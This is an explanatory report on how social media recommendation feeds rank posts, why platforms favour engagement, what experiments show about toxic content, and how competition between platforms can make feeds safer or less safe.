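# How competition between social media platforms affects the trade-off between engagement and safety in recommendation feeds

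## How feeds rank posts and why platforms want engagement

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts or videos a user sees when they open an app such as Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Early feeds mostly listed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Most large platforms now use a recommendation system (or recommender), software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. Platforms train these systems largely to predict engagement, meaning measured activity such as watch time, clicks, comments, shares and return visits. Engagement-based ranking orders posts mainly by how much engagement each is likely to produce.

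A handful of companies run the biggest feeds, and all of them sell advertising. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, Threads and the messaging apps WhatsApp and Messenger. Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns YouTube. The Chinese company ByteDance developed TikTok, Snap makes Snapchat, and X was formerly called Twitter.

### One video's route to the screen

Companies usually describe their ranking systems in general terms, but X (2026) has published code for its main feed, For You, and explained in writing how the parts fit together. Bell (2026) reported in the Engadget article *X is testing a tool* that the company was releasing more of the code in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer traced the newer code with the help of AI, gives many of the numbers missing from X's account.

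Suppose someone posts a clip of a friend riding a bicycle off a garage roof, and a stranger then opens the app. The software can't run its full ranking model on every post, so it first gathers a few thousand candidates. One component, Thunder, fetches recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. The viewer doesn't follow the person who posted the roof clip, so it has to come through another component, Phoenix, which searches everyone else's posts. Phoenix converts the viewer's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and compares the lists. This viewer watched a lot of skateboarding last week, so the clip is a good match and joins the pool. Simple filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen, and posts from accounts the viewer has blocked.

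Next, a neural network adapted from Grok-1, a language model built by the AI company xAI, uses the viewer's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to respond to the clip in various ways. X's written account lists fifteen such responses. Eleven show interest, such as liking, replying, sharing or lingering, and four show displeasure: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The August code makes about sixty predictions, including how many seconds the viewer will spend looking.

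X's feed can promote bicycle stunts without anyone at X writing a rule that favours them. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, engineers still defined hundreds of features by hand in the version Twitter released in 2023, such as whether a post contained images or how many followers its author had. X says it has now removed all of these and that its neural network learns relevance from what users do.

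The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, and adjusts the total. If the viewer doesn't follow the account that posted, as with the roof clip, it cuts the post's score to 75% of its value. It also marks down the second and later posts by the same author, so that one account can't fill the feed. To help newcomers, it may lift the clip to around fifteenth place if the author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the clip has fewer than 1,000 impressions.

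The fifty best posts go through a separate set of visibility rules, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning, or drop it. Thirty-five are shown. The rules are stricter for strangers' posts, because 26 of the checks don't apply to authors the viewer follows. The roof clip could therefore appear to the author's followers and to no one else. The software then places the ads, and may reorder posts so that the ads sit next to suitable material. If our viewer watches the clip to the end, that is added to the history the network uses for its next predictions.

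The other large platforms use the same broad sequence with their own predictions and weights. X's published code may not fully explain even X's own feed. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, questions whether publishing part of the code brings clarity, since the role of the Grok model in setting priorities remains unclear. Platforms also tend to change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about the 2023 release, so the structure is likely to last longer than the particular weights.

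### The score

In general form, the score of a post for a given viewer is:

score = Σ (wₐ × pₐ) − λ × h

Here pₐ is the predicted probability that the viewer will take action *a*, and wₐ is the weight the company gives that action. The sign Σ means that we add up the products for all the actions. The last term is the penalty, where h is the predicted probability that the post is harmful and λ (lambda) sets how much that probability counts. Engineers call lowering a post's rank a demotion. Real systems differ in where they apply the penalty. X includes part of it in the sum, by giving negative weights to actions such as blocking and reporting, and applies much of the rest through its visibility rules.

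*A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists X's weights as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, and −234 for a report. X multiplies these weights by predictions about one viewer, not by totals of what other people have done, so some readers of the code were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer will report a post, the post's score falls by 0.234, which is about what a 47% chance of a like would add. Reports are so rare that they need a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score.

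Comparing the roof clip with a video about mending a flat tyre shows what the weights and the penalty do. The figures are invented.

| Predicted probability | Like | Comment | Share | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre repair | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Roof jump | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

More people would like the repair video, but the stunt would start an argument in the comments. Let a like count 1 and a share 5 throughout, and vary the other two settings:

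| Comment weight | Penalty (λ) | Tyre repair | Roof jump | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.35 | Tyre repair |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 | Roof jump |
| 5 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 | Tyre repair |

In the first row, for example, the repair video scores (1 × 0.20) + (2 × 0.01) + (5 × 0.03) = 0.37. With no penalty, the order flips once the comment weight passes 2.4. With the comment weight at 5, it flips back once the penalty passes about 0.68. The viewer, the videos and the predictions are the same in all three rows. Only the company's settings have changed, and those are decisions that people make. (Facebook made a famous one in 2018, when it adopted a ranking goal called meaningful social interactions.)

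The penalty is also only as accurate as the prediction behind it. If the software underestimates the stunt's danger and sets h at 0.05, the roof jump scores 0.48 even with the penalty and ranks first again.

### How attention becomes revenue

These apps are free for most users because advertisers pay, typically by bidding in automated auctions for space between posts. Advertising revenue is the number of users, times the number of ads each one sees, times the average price of an ad. Longer sessions let a platform show each user more ads without placing them closer together. Engagement can also raise the price, because each like or pause gives the company more evidence about which ads a person might respond to.

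Meta's advertising revenue depends on how many ads it shows and their average price. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of that, or nearly 98%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). The company showed 10% more ads than a year earlier at an average price 14% higher. Together, these increases imply growth of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14 ≈ 1.25), close to the reported 26% after rounding. The same calculation works for the first quarter, when Meta (2026) reported 19% more ads, prices up 12% and revenue up 33%.

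Very little of this growth came from new users. An average of 3.64 billion people a day used at least one Meta app in the third quarter, up only 3% (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, Associated Press). Ads per daily user must then have risen by about 7%, compared with about 14% in the first quarter. These numbers don't show whether people spent longer on the apps or saw more ads in the same amount of time. But Meta already reaches so many people that it has limited room to add more, so the time each of them spends matters a great deal. Meta earns an average of about $17 in advertising revenue per daily user each quarter, or 19 cents a day. That average includes people who only send messages on WhatsApp, so someone who spends hours on Instagram probably brings in much more.

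This is why investors follow user numbers and time spent as well as revenue. Revenue shows how much a company earned from attention over the past three months, while user numbers and time spent give some idea of how much advertising space it will have to sell in the next three. Even small changes get attention. Meta's daily users fell from 3.58 billion in its fourth-quarter results for 2025 to 3.56 billion in March 2026, and the company attributed the dip to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia. The number was back up to 3.60 billion by June, according to Meta's second-quarter results.

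Meta also gives investors figures for time spent on its apps. BitcoinMiningStock's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a summary of one such presentation, lists a 5% rise over the year for Facebook and a rise of more than 30% for video on Instagram. It also attributes a 10% rise on Threads in one quarter to better ranking. Sharma and Kyal's *Meta postQ* (2026), an analysis for S&P Global, links the strength of Meta's advertising business to AI-driven gains in engagement and ad targeting.

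Most people divide their time among several apps. Joining another is free and doesn't require leaving the first. People also use the apps for somewhat different purposes. Someone might use Facebook for relatives, Snapchat for close friends and YouTube for long videos. When one app changes or goes down, some of its users spend the time on another, which economists call substitution.

### How companies measure a change

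A company that wants to raise the comment weight from 2 to 5 will usually run an A/B test first, which gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results. One group might get the new weight for two weeks while another keeps the old one. Because users are assigned to groups at random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is very likely due to the new weight.

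Two weeks may be too short to show a new feed's lasting effect, because people sometimes respond to novelty and then lose interest, and users annoyed by the change may take months to leave. So companies also use a holdout (or backtest), a group that they keep on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. X's code has a related feature that sorts each post-viewer pair into one of a hundred groups and can withhold the posts in a fixed share of those groups, though that share is zero by default.

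Tests produce dozens of measurements, and a change that improves one can worsen another. A guardrail metric is a measure that a proposed change may not worsen by more than a set amount. For example, a team adjusting the weight given to comments might have to show that user reports don't rise by more than 1%. Guardrails can also protect engagement, so a team that wants a larger penalty for harmful posts might have to show that time spent doesn't fall by more than 0.1%. Whether a platform releases a change can depend on which measures are guardrails and how strict their limits are.

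The usual measure of harmful material is prevalence, the share of views, posts or comments that contain a given kind of it. Companies can estimate it by having reviewers label a random sample. If 5 of every 10,000 views are of graphic violence, prevalence by views is 0.05%. On an app with 100 billion views a day, that is 50 million views of graphic violence. Prevalence is also an average, so it doesn't show how those views are spread among users. Because recommendations are personalized, a few users may see such material every day while most never see any, and prevalence could be the same as if everyone saw a little.

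Some of the hardest cases are borderline content, meaning posts that a company regards as harmful although neither the law nor its own rules forbid them. The roof jump might be one. The company has no rule under which to delete it, so it can only lower the post's score to show it to fewer people. The size of that penalty is in effect the company's policy on such posts.

### Three kinds of harm

In this field, safety means protecting users from harmful posts, harmful contact and compulsive use. Ranking contributes to each of these harms in a different way, though people often treat them as one problem.

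Harmful posts do damage through their content, such as encouragement of self-harm, graphic violence or a stunt that children may copy. This is the harm that the penalty in the formula addresses. If the software recognises such a post, it can rank it lower.

Harmful contact comes from other people, such as an adult who seeks out children, a blackmailer, or a group that harasses a classmate. There may be no offending post to demote. The recommender contributes mostly by suggesting accounts, as X does with a "who to follow" panel in the sixth slot of its feed. Effective protections include not suggesting children's accounts to adult strangers and blocking messages from people a child doesn't know.

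Compulsive use is use that a person struggles to stop and that cuts into sleep, school or work. It can happen even when every post is harmless. Someone who watches tyre repair videos until three in the morning, night after night, sees nothing a reviewer would label harmful, so prevalence stays at zero and the penalty never applies. In an A/B test that treats time spent as success, those extra hours count as an improvement.

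## Why ranking for engagement raises exposure to harmful posts

When a feed ranks posts higher because they are likely to draw comments, a furious reply counts the same as a grateful one, so the feed favours posts that attract either. If harmful posts draw more engagement than the posts that would replace them, even a company with no competitors must choose between engagement and safety.

### What people click on and what they want

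Engagement-based ranking relies almost entirely on what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, rather than stated preferences, which people report when asked. If a viewer opens the comments under a post, the software becomes more likely to show them similar posts.

Higher engagement doesn't always mean a better experience. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) describe someone who dislikes running into abusive posts but, having seen one, can't resist reading the comments and perhaps joining in. More abuse in the feed would raise this person's engagement but make their time on the app worse.

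A survey experiment with 4,120 people showed some of them more toxic posts than others, where "toxic" means rude or disrespectful enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%, though they earned nothing by doing so. The experiment also measured how much people would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. There was suggestive evidence that they wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. They wanted no more than usual for a post with swearing, and they found it more entertaining than a clean version. A toxicity score therefore groups together posts that people would rather avoid and posts that they enjoy.

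*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of preference on a real feed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, as X was then called. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in shuffled order. The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers normally vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD a medium one.

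| Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the ranked tweets very slightly more, but among political tweets they preferred the ones the ranking hadn't selected. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spent longer on the app with the ranked feed, so the company's usual measure of success would not have revealed the problem.

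A feed based on what people say they want can still include some harmful posts. Milli and colleagues simulated such a feed by picking, from the same twenty or so tweets, the ten that each person said they valued most. Anger and hostility fell, but the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

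The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured their feeds at one moment. A newer study, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), finds a similar pattern on X, with an important exception. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from election day in November 2024. An AI model decided which posts each account liked and whom it followed, based on a written persona such as an older conservative or a young progressive. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the accounts' For You feeds than in their newest-first feeds (about 5.4% of posts compared with 3.9%), and polarizing posts were 32% more common.

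For left-leaning personas, toxic posts were 80% more common in X's ranked For You feed than in the newest-first feed, but for right-leaning personas there was no significant difference. If engagement ranking promoted toxicity wherever it operated, both groups should have seen more. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking, since For You includes strangers' posts and the newest-first feed doesn't. The AI agents also had instructions to respond to at least one post in five, which may have changed what X showed them.

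In an older and much larger study, Twitter staff and outside academics put about 2 million randomly chosen users on a newest-first feed. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), they found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

X's published code is too incomplete to settle the disagreement. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 release backwards from the finished feed and found 13 places where the running code depends on models, lists or settings that X hasn't published. The parts that decide how posts rank were among the hardest to inspect. The paper also cites weights from the 2023 release, which rewarded conversation, including arguments, by counting one reply as much as 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author engaged with the reply.

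### What happens when toxic posts disappear

An audit shows what a feed contains, but testing whether toxic posts cause people to use the app more requires removing those posts and seeing what users do. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this without the platforms' help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter ads, and had them install a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from a randomly chosen group, without notice, and continued for six weeks. It hid any post, comment or reply that, by its software's estimate, at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed about 7% of what these users would otherwise have seen and cut the average toxicity of their feeds by 73%.

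Their engagement fell slightly. An index combining time spent, posts viewed, reactions, ad clicks and similar measures dropped by 0.054 SD. The effect was clearer on Facebook, where people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer ads. On Twitter they saw 6% fewer ads. The researchers estimated the lost revenue at roughly $440 for the whole study, or about 60 cents per participant, which is small but would add up to a large sum for a company with billions of users.

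The average toxicity of what the treated users wrote also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so hiding a post benefits more people than the one who would have read it. The treated users also spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

One objection is that hiding any posts from a feed tuned for engagement would reduce engagement, whether or not they were toxic. But the survey experiment found the same attraction to toxic posts without altering anyone's feed. An earlier experiment on Facebook also found that showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources had no effect on the time they spent there.

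For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a TikTok-like platform in India. The platform replaced engagement-based ranking with randomly selected posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while another 6 million kept the normal feed. Kalra defined toxic posts as abusive political posts that attacked or threatened India's Muslim minority. Over a month, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the app.

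These two figures overstate how much engagement a platform must give up to make its feed safer. A random feed removes cricket highlights for cricket fans along with the abuse, which probably explains most of the lost time. The figures also overstate the gain in safety, because people with the random feed viewed 14% fewer posts overall, which implies that the toxic share of what they viewed fell by only about 15%. The average also combines opposite effects. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw about half as many as similar users with the normal feed, while those who had seen the fewest, whom personalization had protected, went from about 10 a month to 13.

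Kalra's results also show that much of the demand for toxic posts comes from users. People with the random feed were 18% more likely to share a toxic post when they saw one, and the heaviest consumers of such posts moved some of their time to other apps. Similarly, Milli and colleagues note that research on YouTube finds people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links, without a recommendation.

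Advertisers could in principle reverse the trade-off by paying more to appear in a cleaner feed, or by leaving a toxic one. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, many advertisers said they were worried about appearing beside offensive posts. According to Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, the platform's average price for a thousand ad views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. They take this as a sign that advertisers may respond only weakly to toxicity. But so much else changed at the company in those years that it's hard to be sure, and average prices don't show how many advertisers left.

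Toxic posts may also drive users away, but slowly. Six weeks is long enough for users to miss the arguments in the comments when toxic posts are removed, but too short for users who still see those posts to get tired of the app and delete it. Removing toxic posts could therefore reduce engagement less than these experiments suggest, and over several years it might even increase engagement.

### How creators adapt

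In both experiments, creators had no reason to change their posts, since nearly all of their audience still had the usual feed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how creators respond when a platform changes its ranking for everyone.

Each creator in the model makes one post and makes two decisions: how much quality to put in (q) and how many gaming tricks to use (g). Gaming tricks are anything that raises engagement but makes the post worse for the viewer, such as a misleading headline or a gratuitous insult. In the simplest version:

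- engagement = q + g
- cost to the creator = q + γg
- value to the viewer = q − g/t + α

γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1, so tricks cost a creator less than quality. The viewer's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the value they would get from a post made with no effort. A post with a value of zero is exactly as good as whatever else the viewer could be doing, and viewers skip anything below that. The platform shows the post with the most engagement among those a viewer would accept. Its creator earns 1, while the others earn nothing and still bear their costs.

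Suppose there are two creators, tricks are free (γ = 0), and every viewer has t = 1 and α = 1. Tricks improve a creator's chance of winning, so each creator keeps adding them until the viewer is about to leave, which happens at g = q + 1. After that, a creator can get more engagement only by raising quality, because viewers tolerate more tricks in a better post. The best posts are therefore also the most manipulative.

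The researchers looked for this pattern in Twitter data that Milli's team had collected, using likes as a proxy for quality and the author's anger as a proxy for tricks. Angrier tweets tended to get more likes, but the correlation in the ranked feed was only 0.13. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, since people may like a tweet because it is angry.

In equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing only their own strategy, each creator picks a quality at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If a creator always chose the same quality, a rival could go slightly higher and take the whole prize. A creator who picks 0.6 beats the other 60% of the time and spends 0.6, so they break even on average, as they would with any other choice. The better of the two posts has an average quality of two-thirds.

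We compare this ranking with one that rewards only quality and one that picks a post at random from those the viewer would accept. Each entry is an average for the post the viewer sees.

| Platform ranks by | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Engagement ranking gets creators to work just as hard on quality as quality ranking does, but their tricks cancel out everything viewers would have gained. When posts are recommended at random, creators have no reason to invest in either quality or tricks. Viewers then get plain posts worth 1, which is better than good posts spoiled by tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking always leaves viewers worse off than random recommendation when viewers are identical and α is positive. If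 α is zero or negative, viewers get nothing under either system.

The result is less certain when viewers differ, as real viewers do. In a version of the model based on watch time, with two kinds of viewer, engagement ranking beats random choice in some constructed cases and loses to it in others. If there are many kinds of viewer with very different tolerances, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking, because each creator aims at one small group and has little reason to invest in quality. In such a market, a company that cared only about engagement would have a reason to rank by quality, if it could measure it.

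The model probably understates the harm to people who keep scrolling when they would rather stop. They can end up worse off than they would be without the app. This never happens in the model because viewers decline any post that is worth less to them than their alternatives.

### Facebook's reactions

Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, so publishers and users had time to adapt. In 2016 it added five emoji reactions to the "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. Starting in 2017, its ranking counted each of these as five likes, according to internal documents reported in the Washington Post (Merril and Oremus, 2021, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*). The company took the extra step of choosing an emoji as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). One employee asked whether the higher weight would fill the feed with more controversial posts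 than agreeable ones.

In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts for meaningful social interactions (MSI), a weighted count of reactions, comments and shares, to get people to interact more with each other. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that the formula favoured reactions, long comments and reshares, and that it produced more posts from friends and family but also a surge of divisive material. An outside report in 2019 found that articles about abortion, religion and guns had increased, and that "angry" had become the dominant reaction on many pages.

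Facebook's data scientists confirmed the employee's suspicion the same year, finding that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company penalized bad posts by halving their scores, but this didn't always help. A few posts scored as high as a billion, and half of that was still enough to put them at the top of the feed.

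Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is the best evidence against a fixed trade-off between engagement and safety, because the extra weight on anger had made the feed more harmful without any gain in activity that Facebook could detect. A company has to give up engagement for safety only after it has made all the improvements like this one, and Facebook took years to make this one.

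Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that the Post's focus on anger is misleading, because Facebook gave "love" reactions the same higher weight as "angry" ones. That's a fair point about Facebook's intent, but it doesn't change what the company's researchers found about the posts that attracted angry reactions.

The public knows about this because Frances Haugen, a data scientist at Facebook, photographed thousands of pages of internal documents. Cadwalladr (2026), in *'We have a $1tn company acting desperate'*, recounts how Haugen passed them to Jeff Horwitz, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Haugen came forward in the autumn of 2021 and testified to Congress. Her central claim was that Facebook would keep favouring polarizing and hateful posts as long as it optimized for likes, comments and reshares. Dani Lever, a Facebook spokesperson, replied that the company was working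 to understand which posts create negative experiences and to reduce their distribution, including posts with an unusual number of angry reactions.

More internal research came out in March 2026, when Matt Motyl, a former senior researcher at Meta, gave the BBC dozens of documents. Motyl ran ranking experiments between 2019 and 2023 on up to hundreds of millions of people at a time. The BBC's report, which MyJoyOnline carried, quotes a study in which Facebook researchers wrote that the "engagement based algorithm tends to reward negativity". They expected some publishers to behave well anyway and others to maximize profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing. *Clickbait vs. Quality* makes much the same prediction. The Facebook researchers compared the result to feeding users fast food and warned that this "only works for so long".

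In another of the documents, researchers described the mistake of inferring what people want from what they click on. People react strongly to posts that touch on their moral beliefs, especially when the posts outrage them, and "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it".

The published excerpts contain the researchers' reasoning but few measurements, so we can't determine from them how much extra harm the ranking caused. They do show that people inside the company understood the mechanism. Meta denied any intent, replying that "any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong", but a high weight on reactions will promote outrage even if nobody who chose the weight intended it to.

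### From exposure to harm

Nearly all of this evidence is about harmful posts, mostly rude, hostile or divisive ones. Only Facebook's own findings on the angry reaction cover graphic violence. The experiments don't measure encouragement of self-harm or focus on children, and they provide little evidence about harmful contact. They also can't show whether use was compulsive, because they count minutes, and an extra minute could come from someone enjoying the feed or someone trying to stop.

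Seeing more harmful posts also doesn't necessarily harm people. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed. These users spent less time on the apps and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and their hostility towards the other party didn't detectably change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that a related experiment, which showed people fewer like-minded posts, also left attitudes unchanged. Kalra's random feed had no measurable effect on political attitudes either.

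Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a partial explanation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. Switching the ranking off for people who already used it changed nothing. The researchers think this is because people had followed accounts that the ranking showed them, and went on following them afterwards. If so, experiments that only switch a ranking off will miss effects that it has already had. (People who had chosen the newest-first feed may also differ from everyone else in ways that matter.)

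A change in someone's politics isn't a safety harm, though, and the study found that neither switch affected two measures closer to one, hostility between the parties and people's wellbeing. Much of what the ranking promoted was also harmless, such as posts from entertainment accounts, which were about 21% more common in the ranked feed.

In a second study, *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) repeated the browser-extension design with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit, this time asking about symptoms of anxiety and depression. Hiding toxic posts unexpectedly raised symptoms by 0.15 SD and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Hiding the same number of posts at random had no such effect, so the increase didn't come from seeing fewer posts.

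Loneliness rose most among the possible explanations the team measured. The effect was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. People who can't see their friends' arguments miss part of what their friends are doing, but in this experiment those friends were still arguing and seeing each other's posts. If Facebook demoted toxic posts for everyone, there might be fewer arguments to miss, and no experiment on a few hundred people can show how that would feel.

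## When competition for attention makes feeds less safe, and when it makes them safer

When researchers hid toxic posts from people's feeds, they spent a little more time on other sites. The easier it is to switch to a rival app, the more user time a platform stands to lose if it makes its feed safer and its rivals don't. But people can also switch to leave a feed they dislike, which gives its owner a reason to clean it up. Economists and computer scientists have built models of both effects.

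### A game with two platforms

Suppose platforms A and B must each decide how to treat clips like the roof jump. A "safer" feed heavily penalizes posts that are probably harmful, and an "engaging" feed penalizes them lightly. Each company's profit depends on both choices. The table lists A's profit first, and the figures are invented.

| | B safer | B engaging |
|---|---|---|
| A safer | 10, 10 | 7, 12 |
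| A engaging | 12, 7 | 9, 9 |

If B chooses the safer feed, A earns 12 with the engaging feed and 10 with the safer one. If B chooses the engaging feed, A earns 9 with the engaging feed and 7 with the safer one. A therefore gains 2 by choosing the engaging feed whatever B does, and B is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both choose the engaging feed and earn 9 each, when they would have earned 10 each with two safer feeds.

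Two engaging feeds earn less than two safer ones because neither feed draws users' time from the other, while both face complaints, nervous advertisers and people who give up on social media altogether. A single company that owned both platforms would compare the totals of 20, 19 and 18 and make both feeds safer, because that earns the most.

The companies make this choice again every year, which might help. Suppose B keeps its feed safer for as long as A does, but switches to engaging for good if A ever cheats. By cheating, A gains 2 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If A values each year's profit at a fraction δ of the previous year's, the later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 2 when δ is above two-thirds. Most companies are at least that patient. But B also has to notice the cheating, and platforms rarely publish their weights and penalties. A could lower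 its penalty a little each month and blame the extra engagement on a popular new feature. (Fines can change the payoffs too, as can promises that take effect only if a rival makes the same ones.)

Now suppose people leave a feed they find unsafe. When the two platforms differ, the engaging one earns 9.5 and the safer one 10.5.

| | B safer | B engaging |
|---|---|---|
| A safer | 10, 10 | 10.5, 9.5 |
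| A engaging | 9.5, 10.5 | 9, 9 |

Choosing the safer feed now earns A an extra 0.5 if B also chooses it and 1.5 if B chooses the engaging one, so both companies choose the safer feed without any agreement, rule or goodwill.

In an intermediate case, the market splits. If we swap the two numbers, so that the engaging platform earns 10.5 and the safer one 9.5, each platform does best by choosing the opposite of its rival. One platform then serves people who care about safety, and the other serves everyone else.

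### Joining an app and spending time on it

The game treats a user's choice of platform as a single decision. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) splits it into which apps a person joins and how long they then spend on each.

They call a feature addictive if it makes a platform less worth joining but each further minute on it harder to resist. Examples might include infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications. In the model, each platform first sets its level of addictiveness. A person then sees these levels, decides which platforms to join, and divides a limited amount of time among them. The platforms charge nothing and earn money in proportion to the time people spend on them.

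Habit is one reason a person might behave this way. When deciding whether to install an app, they can consider how it will affect their evenings. By the time they are scrolling at midnight, they are used to a certain amount of stimulation and need more time to get the same satisfaction, so being careful after joining doesn't protect them the way staying off the app would.

In the paper's worked example, a person who spends a hours on an app with addictiveness d gets a benefit of 1 − e^(−(a − d)), and each hour costs them 0.5 in other things they could have done. (The units are arbitrary, but hours are easy to picture.) An addictiveness of 0.1 means that the person needs an extra 0.1 hours to be as satisfied as before. With a single app that isn't addictive at all, they would choose to stop after about 0.69 hours. Solving the example for someone with half an hour to spare, and for someone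 with 1.2 hours, gives these results:

| Time available | Platforms | Addictiveness | Person's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | One | 0 | 0.143 |
| 0.5 hours | Two | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 1.2 hours | One | 0.307 | 0 |
| 1.2 hours | Two | 0.207 | 0.050 |

A monopolist already gets the first person's entire half hour, so it gains nothing by making its app more addictive. With two apps, each can take time from the other by being slightly harder to put down. Both do this, and each still gets fifteen minutes. The person is worse off than with one app, despite having a choice. If both apps had kept their addictiveness at zero, the benefit would have been 0.192.

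The person with 1.2 hours has some time that an app can capture only by being addictive. A monopolist keeps making its app more addictive until the person is about to delete it, which leaves them with no benefit. With two apps, the person can delete the worse one and spend the time on the other, so neither app can be as addictive as the monopolist's. In this example, competition changes from harmful to helpful once a person has more than about 0.81 hours to spare.

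More generally, Ichihashi and Kim prove that competition makes apps more addictive when people's time is scarce enough, and less addictive when they have plenty of it. Under a technical condition, adding apps has the same effect as reducing the time available. They compare the result to a tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer puts too many cattle on shared land, except that people, unlike the land, can refuse to use an app.

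The result is stronger when making an app more addictive costs money, for example because it takes engineers. If the cost is high enough, competing platforms choose more addictive designs than a single owner of the same apps would, however much time people have. All the platforms would then earn more if they agreed on a maximum level of addictiveness, as in the first version of our game.

In a version of the model where people can use only one app, competition brings addictiveness down to zero, because each platform has to persuade people to choose it over its rivals. In practice most people use several apps, so a platform can gain time from people who would never consider deleting a rival's app. Even then, competition does harm only when the features that keep people scrolling differ from the ones they would have signed up for. If a feature makes an app both better to have and harder to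 put down, as a more interesting feed might, competition leads to more of it and users benefit.

A limit on total screen time can stop a monopolist from trying to extend the session, but two platforms will still compete for the minutes it allows. A limit on each app would end that competition. Few people would have a reason to adopt limits on their own, since one person's restraint doesn't change how a platform designs its app for everyone.

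The model has one user, who foresees the effects of an app perfectly and has no friends on it. That is a poor description of a thirteen-year-old joining Snapchat because the rest of the class has. If people can't tell how addictive an app is before they join, a platform gains nothing by being less so, and only the fight for minutes is left. The finding that a monopolist chooses zero also relies on an assumption in the simplest version, where the monopolist would earn the same with a slightly more addictive app and picks the one that is better for the user. (The version with costs doesn't need this assumption.)

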